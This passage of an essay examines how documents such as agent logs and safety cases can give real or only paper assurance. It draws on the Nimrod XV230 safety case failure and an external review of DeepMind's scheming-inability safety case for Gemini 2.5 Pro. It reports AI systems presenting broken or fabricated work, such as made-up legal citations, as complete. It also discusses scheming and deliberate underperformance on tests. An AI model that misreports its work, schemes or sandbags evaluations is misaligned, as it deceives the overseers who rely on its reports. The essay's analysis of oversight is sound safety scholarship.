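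Ng and colleagues collected 32 cases, one of them disputed, in which an AI system presented its work as correct or complete when it was not. In 13 the system had made something up, such as a legal citation, and in eight the result was broken. They chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often AI systems misreport. Fairly simple checks, such as looking up the citation, would have exposed the false reports.

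The proposed records are hard to alter unnoticed. Each entry contains a hash, a short code computed from the entry and the previous hash. If someone changes an entry, the codes from that point on no longer match. This protects the log from an agent that edits a line, but a company that controls the whole log could rewrite it and recompute every code. To prevent that, the company would have to send the latest code to an outsider every day or so, which would cost almost nothing and not reveal the log's contents.

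Such a record meets most of the conditions because it is specific, it comes from the work itself, and an auditor can sample it at random. It can still be incomplete, because it covers only the systems that someone connected to it. A correct record of a test can also mislead if the test is poor. Ng and colleagues cite research in which 7.8% of plausible software fixes failed the developers' full set of tests.

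Most developers of agents already collect much of this material. Of the 12 systems that Ng and colleagues examined, 11 recorded the output of the agent's tools and nine recorded changes to files. Only two had a documented rule that work must pass a check before it is accepted as finished. One of those was a benchmark, and the other depended largely on tests its users had written. The researchers relied on public documentation, so they may have missed internal checks.

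### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case sets out the reasons for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each. It should be more informative than a set of policies and test reports, because whoever writes it has to explain why the evidence justifies the conclusion. Safety cases are common in British nuclear power, aviation and defence, and one defence safety case failed badly.

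On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe low in the fuselage, in an area that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The design flaws behind the fire were decades old.

The Nimrod had a safety case, finished the year before, that was meant to find such flaws. *Normalisation of Deviance*, an article in the London Review of Books, quotes the official finding that the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. BAE Systems, which made the aircraft, did the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

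The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". According to the executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe, number H73, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.

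QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team did not read them carefully, and later classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable". Nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

The document itself carried some information. It listed the fatal hazard, and a careful reader of the reports could probably have discovered how much work was unfinished. Anyone could also have checked the claims against the aircraft. The sign-off carried almost no information, because the adviser would have signed whatever the reports contained. In the terms of the earlier calculation, QinetiQ's likelihood ratio was close to 1. An auditor's pass should therefore come with a record of what they checked, since it is not enough that someone could check the document.

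*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists a dozen similar faults in military safety cases generally, including great length, equal attention to trivial and catastrophic hazards, and the use of consultants who might never have seen the equipment. The engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing its safety case, and very few knew that it existed. Audits looked at the process and not the substance. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety".

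An earlier inquiry into a rail crash had heard much the same about railway safety cases, including that auditors tended to "chase paper trails". Length remains a problem in other industries. Offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, according to Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation*, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one.

One disaster cannot show how often safety cases fail, because aircraft that don't crash don't get an inquiry. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, argue that the problem is wider. They use "probative blindness" for safety work that reassures people without justification, and find it in everyday practice as well as in accidents. Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases "invaluable" if people used them properly, and recommended that the Ministry of Defence write shorter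 ones in-house, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The ministry still calls safety cases best practice in its guidance, and the British nuclear regulator, ONR, includes the Nimrod failings in its guidance to inspectors.

### Safety cases for AI

Several AI researchers want developers to write safety cases for their most capable models. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work and that critics say they give false assurance. Their main point is that making the argument for safety explicit exposes gaps that a collection of test results can hide. Whoever writes a safety case has to start by assuming the system is unsafe, define what would be safe enough, and state the conditions under which the argument holds.

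In their illustrative example, the developer must show that the yearly chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people is below 1 in 10 million. Showing this from a record of safe operation would take about 30 million years without such an event (three divided by the target rate). The developer therefore has to argue from something else, such as the model's inability to cause that much harm, and a reviewer can then challenge that argument.

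*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that a red team should review each safety case and be able to reject it before it reaches whoever decides on the release. This would help prevent another uncritical sign-off. Buhl and colleagues also concede that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model.

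Some safety engineers think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without the engineering practice behind it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that in most proposals the safety case is written when a model is ready for release. In other industries, engineers begin it during design and keep revising it until the system goes out of use. An aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not simply because it did not crash in tests. They warn that a safety case assembled at the end could provide safety only on paper. Their objection draws on long experience in engineering rather than on schools, and it supports the condition that a document should come from the work itself.

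The best evidence on how well an AI safety case withstands criticism comes from one that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. To cause such harm, the model would need to be as stealthy as the most capable humans and understand its own situation, and tests suggested that it fell short.

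*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that six people worked on for about a day a week over three months. For each piece of evidence, the reviewers asked whether it was more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth to cause harm in real use. Their findings on the model's awareness of its situation were split in the same way.

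The reviewers did not publish likelihood ratios because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The same concerns apply to the calculation at the start of this section. If five tests share a flaw, they are not five independent reasons for confidence, so it would be wrong to multiply their ratios as if they were.

The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither failure required stealth. The CrowdStrike example is a good one, but Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

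The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard that a release would need. They also praised it for being unusually explicit. They could look for counterexamples only because DeepMind had committed to a premise that might be false. A regulator should therefore not conclude that a developer with a criticised safety case is less safe than one whose vague policy attracted no criticism.

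Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to rename safety cases "risk cases", because authors who set out to show that a system is safe tend to succeed. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry reviewed and rejected the idea, and they are sceptical of a similar suggestion for AI. The name probably matters less than whether someone has the job of arguing against the safety case. Barrett and colleagues wrote three such "counter-cases" to DeepMind's argument. In one, they pointed out that the tests could not rule out that the model had deliberately done badly.

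### Documents that fix responsibility

A signed risk assessment may be poor evidence that a model is safe, but it records who decided to release the model and what they claimed to know. A court can use that record if people are harmed. Buhl, Sett and colleagues suggest that regulators could also look back at a safety case to judge whether a developer had been negligent.

The Nimrod Review suggests that safety documents can help investigators hold individuals responsible. It singled out ten people for significant criticism: three managers at BAE Systems, three members of the ministry's project team, two people at QinetiQ and two senior officials who had presided over years of cuts. The safety case and the record of its approval presumably made it much easier to establish who had done what. Without these documents, everyone could have blamed a vague institutional failure.

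Being able to assign blame after an accident is a good reason to require documents, but it does not make a pass more informative on the day of the audit. A signature identifies who is to blame if the aircraft burns, and QinetiQ's uninformed signature was as valid for that purpose as an informed one. An insurer or a hospital that reads the certificate wants to know whether there will be an accident, and assigning blame three years later does not help them predict one.

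Liability can make documents more accurate if their authors expect false statements to be discovered. A manager who could lose a career over a false statement has a reason to check it first. But this works only for claims specific enough to be false. Lawyers who fear a lawsuit will remove such claims where they can, so the threat of liability may make documents vaguer without making anyone more careful. Liability is also weakest for catastrophes, because the damage could exceed what the company can pay.

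Blame can also discourage the candour that a safety case needs. Barrett et al. recommend a no-blame culture in which colleagues can challenge a safety case freely, and they recommend that the organisation, not an individual, be its author. The Nimrod Review criticised ten people but also recommended a "just culture" and better reporting.

Regulators could reduce the conflict by separating two kinds of document. A senior executive would sign a short list of specific claims about a named version of the model, such as which tests it passed and which safeguards were running. The executive would be liable if they knew a claim was false or had not tried to find out. Engineers' doubts, failed tests and draft criticisms would stay in the working records, where auditors could sample them but nobody would face a penalty just for writing them down. A court would still want those records after a disaster,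 so the protection could never be complete, and engineers would know that when they wrote them.
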